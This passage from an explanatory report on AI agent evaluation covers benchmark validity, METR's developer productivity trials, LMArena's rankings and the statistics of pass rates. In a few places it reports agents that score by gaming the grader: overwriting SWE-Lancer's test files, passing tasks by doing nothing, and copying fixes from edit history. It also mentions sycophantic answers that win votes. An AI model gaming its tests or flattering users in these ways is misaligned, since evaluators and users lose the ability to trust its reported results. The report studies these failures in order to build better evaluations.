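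METR's maintainers also reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one of them. This result and OpenAI's finding that most of the tasks it audited were flawed can both be true, because a patch that fails an unfair test can also have faults of its own. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tasks and tests were fair, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge the patches.

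### Task validity, outcome validity and construct validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, from July 2025, classifies these faults using two criteria. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can complete a task exactly when it has the ability being tested. It has *outcome validity* if the grader passes a trial exactly when the agent has completed the task. The do-nothing agent passed τ-bench's airline tasks without knowing any airline rules, which is a failure of task validity. Verified lacks outcome validity because its tests are weak.

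The researchers turned these ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, whose items include whether the agent can reach the answers and whether someone has shown that each task is solvable. They applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. In OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered a leading agent's score on that part by 28 points.

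The researchers estimated that the largest errors were 100% in relative terms, which would mean reporting a 40% success rate for an agent whose true rate is 20%. Many errors were much smaller. In WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, the overestimate was at most 5.2 percentage points. The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability. One of its graders counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a database's log, even if the database had never run it. The repairs reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points.

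Even with sound tasks and graders, a benchmark may lack construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the ability it claims to measure. Verified became a standard measure of software engineering, but Brand and Denain point out that about 90% of its tasks would each take an experienced engineer less than an hour, that most are bug fixes, and that nearly half come from Django. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can make small repairs to well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new system or work on a company's private code.

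Benchmarks often don't measure what their names suggest. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented evidence for construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

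One of Bean and colleagues' examples is AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score does not predict how it would do with larger numbers. They recommend defining the ability being tested precisely, choosing tasks that represent its full range, and testing separately for unrelated skills such as producing the required output format. Their percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. They also counted any evidence of validity a paper offered, whether or not it was convincing.

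### When a flawed benchmark can still rank models

The day after OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro, Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) warned that every purchasing decision based on Pro's scores that year had relied on a dataset in which nearly one task in three was defective. Those decisions could still have been right, because a buyer mainly needs to know which agent is better, and a faulty benchmark can often show that. If 30% of the tasks rejected every patch, an agent that solved 80% of the sound tasks would score 56% and still rank above one that solved 60% of them, which would score 42%.

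Anyone can also run automatic tests on a new model within hours, while METR would have to pay maintainers to review a new set of patches. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models.

This defence works for large differences between agents, provided that the faults affect them about equally. Broken tasks make up only about 30% of Pro, so they cannot alone explain the rise in scores from 23.3% to 80.3%. On the repaired version, with no access to GitHub, even the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87% of the tasks. Memorised answers may have contributed to the rise, but much of the improvement was probably real.

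The defence fails when a fault helps or harms only some models. Copying from the edit history raised Claude's scores on Pro but not those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it could have changed the models' order. Small leads are also unreliable, partly because of sampling error. Even a correct ranking is a poor guide to how often an agent will succeed at a company's own work.

A new benchmark that ranks models differently does not prove that the old one was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on Pro and zero on DeepSWE, whose tasks require more than five times as much code. VentureBeat took the gap as a sign that some mid-tier models had been overperforming on easier and possibly contaminated tests, but a weaker model could solve many of Pro's tasks without contamination and still solve none of DeepSWE's.

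A repaired benchmark may be too easy to distinguish the best models, so Dan and colleagues also report results on 51 hard tasks from V2.

| System | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash scores slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set but solves 15 fewer of the hard tasks. The two ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of the gap. A team that needs an agent for difficult changes would still learn more from the hard tasks than from the overall score.

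AI models have made faults easier to find, but their reports need checking. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes an agent that has audited 168 benchmarks, and cites a test of automated auditors against defects that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged. In that test, crediting an auditor for every defective task it flagged, even when it had not identified the actual defect, overstated the share of defects it found by up to 54 percentage points. Human reviewers also miss faults. OpenAI found serious faults in at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, although three developers had approved each one.

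## Experiments and votes that test human impressions

People who judge AI systems by using them can be wrong, as can engineers who review benchmark tasks. Researchers can measure how wrong these impressions are only when the question is specific. Someone who says a system "feels better" might mean that its answers are more pleasing, that they are more often correct, or that it saves time. Time saved is the easiest of these to check, because researchers can compare people's estimates with measured times.

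### A randomised trial of time saved

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed real bugs and feature requests to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The group completed 246 issues between February and June 2025.

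The researchers defined the effect of AI as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The measured value was +0.19. They also asked the programmers and two groups of outside experts what they expected.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time |
|---|---|
| Programmers, before starting | 24% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
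| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers, after finishing | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

An issue that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to about 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain (the confidence interval is 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% saving the programmers thought they had made. The raw difference was 34%, which the researchers adjusted because the issues in the AI group were slightly harder by the programmers' own forecasts.

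The programmers had a fair idea of which issues would take longest. Their forecasts for individual issues correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They also reported how long they had spent on each issue, and Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from those reports. Their mistake was in comparing work done with AI to work done without it. A programmer fixes each bug only once, so one who finishes in two hours with AI never sees how long the work would have taken without it.

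Screen recordings show that when the programmers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort. Easier work may feel faster, though the researchers could not establish whether the programmers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

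The slowdown also depended on the setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers already knew them well, which left less for an AI to add. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that AI features cut their time by about 21%, again with a wide confidence interval. METR's trial is therefore better evidence that experts can misjudge how much time AI saves them than that AI slows programmers down.

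### Measuring speed once agents were common

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a group made up of ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial gave an unreliable signal. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include zero.

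The main difficulty was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and does nothing for the other six. AI saves 32% of the total time, but if the programmer withholds those four tasks, the trial will measure no saving.

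METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task took. METR believes the true saving was probably larger than its estimates and that AI sped up programmers more in early 2026 than a year before. The 19% slowdown is not a good estimate of the effect of current tools.

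A reluctance to work without AI does not show how much time it saves. One of the original programmers wrote "I really like using AI!" when METR invited them back, but people can like a tool for reasons other than speed. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, and they estimated that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind. The survey and the trials covered different people and work, so the gap between their results does not measure how much the respondents exaggerated.

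METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that nobody can choose which work to submit. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on one task, and doesn't show how much time either model saves over working without AI.

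When asked whether an agent saves time, programmers may also count the time they save themselves and miss the extra work for their colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of software work at 718 companies that adopted AI at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so the companies' output grew less than their programmers' productivity.

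### Blind votes on LMArena

People are better at judging whether an answer pleases them. The website LMArena, which opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena, collects such judgements. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. LMArena has reported over 3 million votes on more than 400 models. Hiding the names stops voters from favouring a company they like, and because visitors keep writing new prompts, the answers are harder to memorise than those of a fixed benchmark.

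Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also used to rank players in sports and games. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that a voter prefers A, setting ties aside, is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose A has a rating of 1300 and B has 1200. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The probability that a voter prefers A is therefore 1/1.56, or 64%, so voters would prefer B about 36 times in 100. A ten-point lead would give A a probability of only 51.4%.

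Arena's software finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. This method takes opponents' strength into account, so a model doesn't gain an advantage from meeting weak opponents, as it would with a simple average of wins. It can also compare two models that never met, as long as other match-ups connect them. But it gives each model a single rating. If programmers prefer model A and novelists prefer model B, which one ranks higher will depend on how many of each group vote.

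Votes also depend on how an answer looks. In August 2024 Arena's researchers added the answers' length and formatting to the statistical model, to estimate how models would rank if their answers were alike in both. Length had the largest effect. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models, fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. A longer answer may be better because it contains more information, so the adjustment can also remove some real differences in quality.

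### Llama 4 Maverick and private variants

In April 2025 Meta announced its model Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score that put it in second place. The score came from votes for an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the model that developers could download. Sample conversations released by Arena showed that the experimental version gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. Arena said Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer. When Arena tested the downloadable model, it came 32nd.

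*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published later that month, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025, and the researchers found none from academic labs. A company could test many variants and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard and had complained to Arena about how rarely voters saw them.

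Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. If a company tested 27 identical copies and each score had a standard error of ten points, the highest would on average be about 20 points too high. The expected win rate against an equally good model would then be 53% instead of 50%. The advantage shrinks as more votes reduce the standard error.

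The researchers tried this by submitting the same small model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise. The scores also count in the voters' favour, since a 17-point gap implies a 52% win rate, close to the even split expected for identical models.

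The two sides disagree about how much private testing raises scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the gain in its simulation inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that such results depend on how different the variants are assumed to be. It calculated that picking the best of 50 variants would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. Arena's figure is more plausible as an estimate of the gain from luck alone. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, and part of that gap may have been a real difference in how much voters liked them. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps a company find the version people prefer.

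Arena also denied favouritism, saying that any company could test as many variants as Arena's system had room for and that this policy had been public since March 2024. According to The Decoder, Arena defended its rankings by saying they "reflect millions of fresh, real human preferences". The critics' evidence does not contradict this. Their stronger point is that the public saw only the preferences that companies chose to publish.

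Arena promised in its reply that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends this to any model that Arena first tested anonymously, marking its score as preliminary, but does not specify how many new votes are enough. A company that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. This rule addresses the Maverick problem. In April 2026 the policy still let companies choose a system prompt for a public model, which could change the model's style, but a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions that option. Companies may still test many private variants without publishing the scores.

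### Pleasing answers and correct ones

With enough votes, Arena reliably shows which answers people like when they read them. The votes are weaker evidence of which answers are correct, because a visitor who asks about a medicine or a tax rule may not know the correct answer and may have no reason to look it up before voting. Votes can also favor sycophantic answers. In OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, users seemed to like the sycophantic model, which some expert testers had found slightly off.

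Singh and colleagues also tested whether a model can get better at pleasing users without getting better at other work. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts of the kind Arena's users write, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the Arena data brought only limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an LLM judge, rather than human voters, graded ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show how far the model would have risen on the real leaderboard.

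People judge correctness better when they know the subject and can check the result. The programmers in METR's first trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They knew their projects well and could run the programs, so they had good reason for their rejections. Checking took about 9% of their working hours when they used AI, and the trial did not count the mistakes they missed. An expert's rejection is therefore good evidence of a fault, and stronger evidence than approval is of a correct answer, especially if the expert has seen only the agent's own report of its work.

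### Reviewers' own test prompts

Many people form their first opinion of a new model from a few prompts of their own. The best known is Willison's "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle", which he has given to each new model since October 2024. The model has to write code that draws the picture. The task is unusual, and anyone can judge the result, for example by checking whether the wheels are attached to the frame. The prompt began as a joke about how hard models are to compare, but Willison (2026) recalls in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* that for the first year the quality of the drawings matched the quality of the models surprisingly well.

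Using models for real work did not always reveal their differences any better. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) describes a weekend of early access to Opus 4.5, which did most of the work on a large revision of one of his programs, across 39 files. When his access ended, he went back to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace". He concluded only that his work had not revealed a difference between the models. Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4.5 80.9%, a gap too small to notice in a weekend's work.

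Willison blamed himself for not keeping a collection of tasks that the best models still failed. Such tasks are more useful than ordinary work because the result can change from failure to success. If every earlier model has failed a task in several attempts and a new one succeeds each time, a handful of trials is good evidence of an improvement on that task. He wanted AI companies to publish such examples with each release, which he would find more exciting than a small gain on a benchmark.

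By July 2026 he considered the link between pelicans and model quality "mostly severed". GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, but he did not think it was as capable as Fable. The drawing also doesn't test whether a model can use tools reliably through a long conversation, which he thinks matters most in current models. He now advises against using pelicans to compare models but still asks models to draw them. He learned from one prompt that Kimi K3 used 13,241 reasoning tokens to draw a 3,417-token picture, at a cost of 25 cents. The model was probably also receiving hidden instructions, because his short prompt counted as 95 tokens.

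A famous prompt has another weakness, since companies could train their models on it. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) looked for signs of this by asking seven models to draw every combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times. An LLM judge scored the 1,008 pictures from 1 to 5. If a company had trained on the prompt, its model's pelicans on bicycles should have been better than its other pelicans and bicycles would predict. No model's clearly were, and the combination ranked 42nd of the 48. But the confidence intervals were about 0.6 points either way, so the test would have missed a small advantage. It also could not detect training that improved a model's drawing in general, which Willison, in *pelican-riding-a-bicycle*, says Google's staff have done.

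The study also shows how a few examples can mislead. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, but so did 81% of all the animals on bicycles and 78% of all the pelicans, and with 48 combinations it is not surprising that one was unanimous. Someone who had looked only at pelicans on bicycles might have taken their shared direction as evidence of a memorised picture.

A private prompt avoids the risk that developers deliberately train a model on it, and repeating it on every new model allows comparison on the same task. It can reveal a task that has become possible, a jump in cost, a change in style or broken output. A few trials cannot show how often a model fails, since a model that fails one time in five will still pass three trials in a row about half the time. A few prompts also cannot show how well a model does on different kinds of work. Willison knew from experience that Opus 4.8 could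 write a simple database query service without close review, but when Fable arrived he did not know how to build the same trust quickly.

In July 2026 Willison released smevals, which helps turn personal prompts into a more systematic test. It runs a set of prompts on several models, stores the answers and grades them separately, so a user can change the grading rules without paying for new answers. One example in his *46 posts tagged "evals"* has models write haikus and checks that each has exactly three lines.

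## The statistics of scores and repeated runs

A test suite covers more of the requests an agent might receive than a handful of favourite prompts does, but still only some of them. A different selection would have produced a different score, and a tester can calculate how far apart two such scores are likely to be.

### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose the shop's refund agent would pass a share $p$ of all the tasks the shop could have written. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. A single result lies $1-p$ above the average with probability $p$, and $p$ below it with probability $1-p$. Its variance, the average squared distance from $p$, is therefore

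$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent results add up. The pass rate is the sum of $n$ results divided by $n$, which divides the variance of the sum by $n^2$ and leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of this is the standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The tester doesn't know $p$, so they use the observed pass rate instead. With enough tasks, the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed rate to 1.96 above it, contains the true rate about 95% of the time.

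If an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is about 9 points either way, from 61% to 79%. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the interval is about 3.5 points either way. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. The standard error formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a larger set of possible tasks. This suits a shop that wants to know how its agent will handle next month's requests, but not someone who cares only about the particular questions in the test, such as a list of unsolved mathematical problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that the only uncertainty in that case comes from the model's answers varying between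 runs.

The formula is also unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true pass rates. With 100 tasks, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. The formula fails most obviously when an agent passes every task. With 20 passes out of 20, the standard error is zero, which would mean that the agent is certain never to fail.

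Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software includes, or a simple Bayesian calculation. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 70 out of 100, it runs from 60% to 78%, almost the same as the ordinary interval. Using the Wilson interval therefore matters most for small suites and for scores near 0% or 100%, including the near-100% scores expected on a regression suite.

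### Related tasks and repeated trials

A shop might create 100 tasks by inventing ten customers and writing ten versions of each one's story. If the agent misunderstands one customer's order, it may fail all ten versions. The 100 results then contain much less information than 100 unrelated ones, so the ordinary standard error is too small.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between results within a group of related questions. For Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It was nearly twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages.

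For groups of equal size, a standard formula from survey research gives the loss. If each group has $m$ tasks and the results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked this on school mathematics problems generated from templates, where $\rho$ was about 0.74. With ten variants of each template, the factor is 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points, and multiplying it by the square root of 7.7 gives 9.4, close to the 9.2 points by which scores actually varied.

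Tasks from the same SWE-bench Verified project have much less in common, with a typical $\rho$ of about 0.04. Even so, Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two projects give only about as much information as 26 chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

Clustered standard errors are reliable only with a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two projects and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects, the 95% intervals contained the full benchmark score only 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because a single project gives no information about how projects differ. Qiu instead estimates $\rho$ from earlier results on a wider set of tasks, which worked well for ordinary pass rates but not for pass@16. A shop that tests its agent with ten simulated customers would usually do better to add more customers than to rely on this method.

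Repeated trials of one task are also related results. They reduce the variation that comes from the agent behaving differently from run to run, but not the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. With $n$ tasks and $K$ trials of each,

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{tasks}}$ measures how much the success rate differs between tasks, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the average variance of a single trial on a given task. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, four trials cut it by half, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds.

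A tester who treats repeated runs of the same task as independent will be overconfident. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3. More trials per task would have made the wrong figure even smaller without adding any information about other tasks.

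Scores on public benchmarks vary enough from run to run to matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 coding-agent set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified, changing nothing between runs. The gap between a set-up's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Some variation remained even with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, set to zero. Miller advises against using this setting just to reduce noise. A model that would answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time may then answer it correctly every time, and one that would be right 40% of the time may always get it wrong. These more extreme success rates make the score depend more on the choice of questions, and the tester is no longer measuring the model that customers will use.

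### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Teams usually want to know whether one version is better than another. If the two versions ran on separate samples of tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two scores' variances. If they ran on the same tasks, the comparison can be much more precise, because both versions tend to score lower on harder tasks. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference in score on each task and finding the standard error of those differences.

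Suppose the shop's engineers test an old and a new prompt on the same 1,000 tasks. The old prompt passes 800 and the new one 770. An engineer who sees only these totals has to treat the samples as separate. The interval for the change in pass rate then runs from a fall of 6.6 points to a rise of 0.6, so the new prompt might have made no difference.

The engineer then looks at individual tasks and finds that the versions gave the same result on 900 of them. The old version alone passed 65, and the new version alone passed 35. If $d$ is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree and $\delta$ is the difference between their scores, the paired standard error is

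$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

Here it is about 1 point, so the interval runs from a fall of 5 points to a fall of 1. The new prompt is almost certainly worse, and the engineer needed no extra trials to learn this.

McNemar's test uses the same information. It calculates how often the 100 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 65 to 35 if each were decided by a fair coin toss, which is less than once in 250 attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies the test to a stricter result, whether an agent passed a task on every run, so it detects tasks that have become reliable or stopped being reliable.

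Pairing works even better with repeated trials. It cancels out the shared difficulty of the tasks, and most of the remaining variation is usually between runs, which averaging can reduce. Wang calculated how far apart two models' scores must be on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be statistically significant. The threshold is 11 points when the models are compared as separate samples with one answer per problem. Pairing or averaging alone lowers it to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

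Paired comparison requires results for each task, so readers who have only two companies' published totals cannot use it. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual paired intervals were also too narrow for small suites, and they recommend a Bayesian paired method instead. This method can also give the probability that one version is better than the other, which may be easier to act on than an interval.

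### How many tasks it takes to find a regression

Before running a comparison, a team can calculate whether its suite is large enough. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a stated size, known as 80% power. To avoid false alarms, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, making 2.8 in all. The number of tasks is therefore

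$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times V}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the change to be detected and $V$ is the variance of the difference on one task.

A fall from 80% to 77% is roughly the size of the drop that Anthropic traced to one line of Claude Code's prompt. To detect this fall with separate samples, each version needs roughly 2,900 tasks, because $V$ is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.77 \times 0.23$, or about 0.337. If both versions run on the same tasks and disagree on 10% of them, $V$ is about 0.099, and roughly 860 tasks are enough.

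The less often the two versions disagree, the fewer tasks a paired comparison needs. If they disagreed on 20% of tasks, the team would need about 1,700 tasks. If their results were independent, they would disagree on about 34%, and pairing would not reduce the number needed. Some disagreement is due to chance, since an agent that passes a task half the time will often get different results on two runs. Running each task several times and comparing the averages reduces this chance variation.

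Large changes need far fewer tasks. These figures are for separate samples:

| Fall from 80% to | Tasks per version for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36 |
| 70% | 290 |
| 77% | 2,900 |
| 79% | 25,600 |

With 50 tasks per version and scores near 50%, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 28 points. With 20 tasks, the difference has to be about 44 points for the same chance, though the formula is only approximate for so few tasks. These figures support Anthropic's advice to begin with 20 to 50 tasks while changes to the agent still have large effects.

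Once the agent is good, the same suite can rarely detect small changes. If a team with 50 tasks sees no significant fall after an update, the update may still have done harm, because the team would probably have missed a fall of ten points. Even when both versions run the same 500 tasks and their results differ on 10% of them, the team can reliably detect only a change of about 4 points. A product team that cannot write 860 realistic tasks can still use narrow tests of single behaviours, because a small change in the overall score may come from a large change in one behaviour.

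### pass@k and pass^k

An average pass rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or fails different ones at random. Two other measures help to distinguish these cases. For a task that the agent passes with probability $p$, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

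With a 75% chance of success per trial, the chance of three successes in a row is $0.75^3$, or 42%. The chance of at least one success in three trials is 98%.

pass@k suits work in which one good attempt is enough and something can recognise it, as when a coding agent writes several patches and automated tests pick out one that works. It doesn't suit refunds, because three attempts might pay the customer three times. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because a customer-service agent should behave correctly every time it receives the same request.

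A tester doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate both measures from $n$ trials of a task with $c$ successes, where $n$ is at least $k$. The estimators count the possible groups of $k$ trials:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ trials from $n$. If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, there are 120 possible groups of three trials, and 35 of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. One group contains only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%.

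Cubing the observed 70% would give 34% for pass^3 instead of 29%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average, because it counts the same successful trial more than once. Cubing also raises the estimate more after lucky results than it lowers it after unlucky ones.

Testers should calculate each measure separately for every task, then average the results. Three hypothetical agents, each with a mean pass rate of 75%, show why.

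| Success rates on the tasks | Mean | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every task | 75% | 42% | 98% |
| 100% on half, 50% on the other half | 75% | 56% | 94% |
| 100% on three-quarters, 0% on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the middle row, half the tasks have a pass^3 of 100% and half have $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, so the average is 56%. Cubing the mean would give 42%. The mean is correct in every row, but it doesn't show whether the shop could pick out the failing tasks and send them to staff, as it could with the last agent but not the first.

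Real agents fall between these extremes. In Li, Ko and colleagues' *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a mean pass rate of 66.5% on simulated business tasks and passed 47.5% of them in all 20 trials. If its chance of passing had been 66.5% on every task, it would have passed almost none of them in all 20 trials.

pass^k can also be misread. It describes repeated attempts at the same task, not a day's work. If three customers arrive with randomly chosen requests, the chance that an agent serves all three correctly is 42% for every agent in the table. A higher pass^3 at the same mean indicates that failures are more predictable, and the agent still makes just as many of them.

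### What a run without failures proves

An agent that works unattended may need a failure rate well below 1%, and showing this takes many trials. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% when

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 299$$

If an agent completes a set of trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. About 300 clean trials therefore put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 put it below 1 in 1,000. After 50 clean trials, the failure rate could still be almost 6%, which would mean nearly 60 mistakes a day for a shop that gets a thousand refund requests a day.

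The test is also hard for a good agent to pass. An agent that fails once in 200 trials on average meets the 1% standard, but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 without a failure. The team can allow for one failure by running about 470 trials, but it has to choose this rule beforehand. A team that keeps adding trials until the result looks good enough no longer has 95% confidence.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent. Anthropic warns that several trials can fail together if the test machine runs out of memory. Results on related tasks may not be independent either, as discussed above. If 300 trials consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the agent always does the same thing on a given task, the team has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is about 10%, not 1%.

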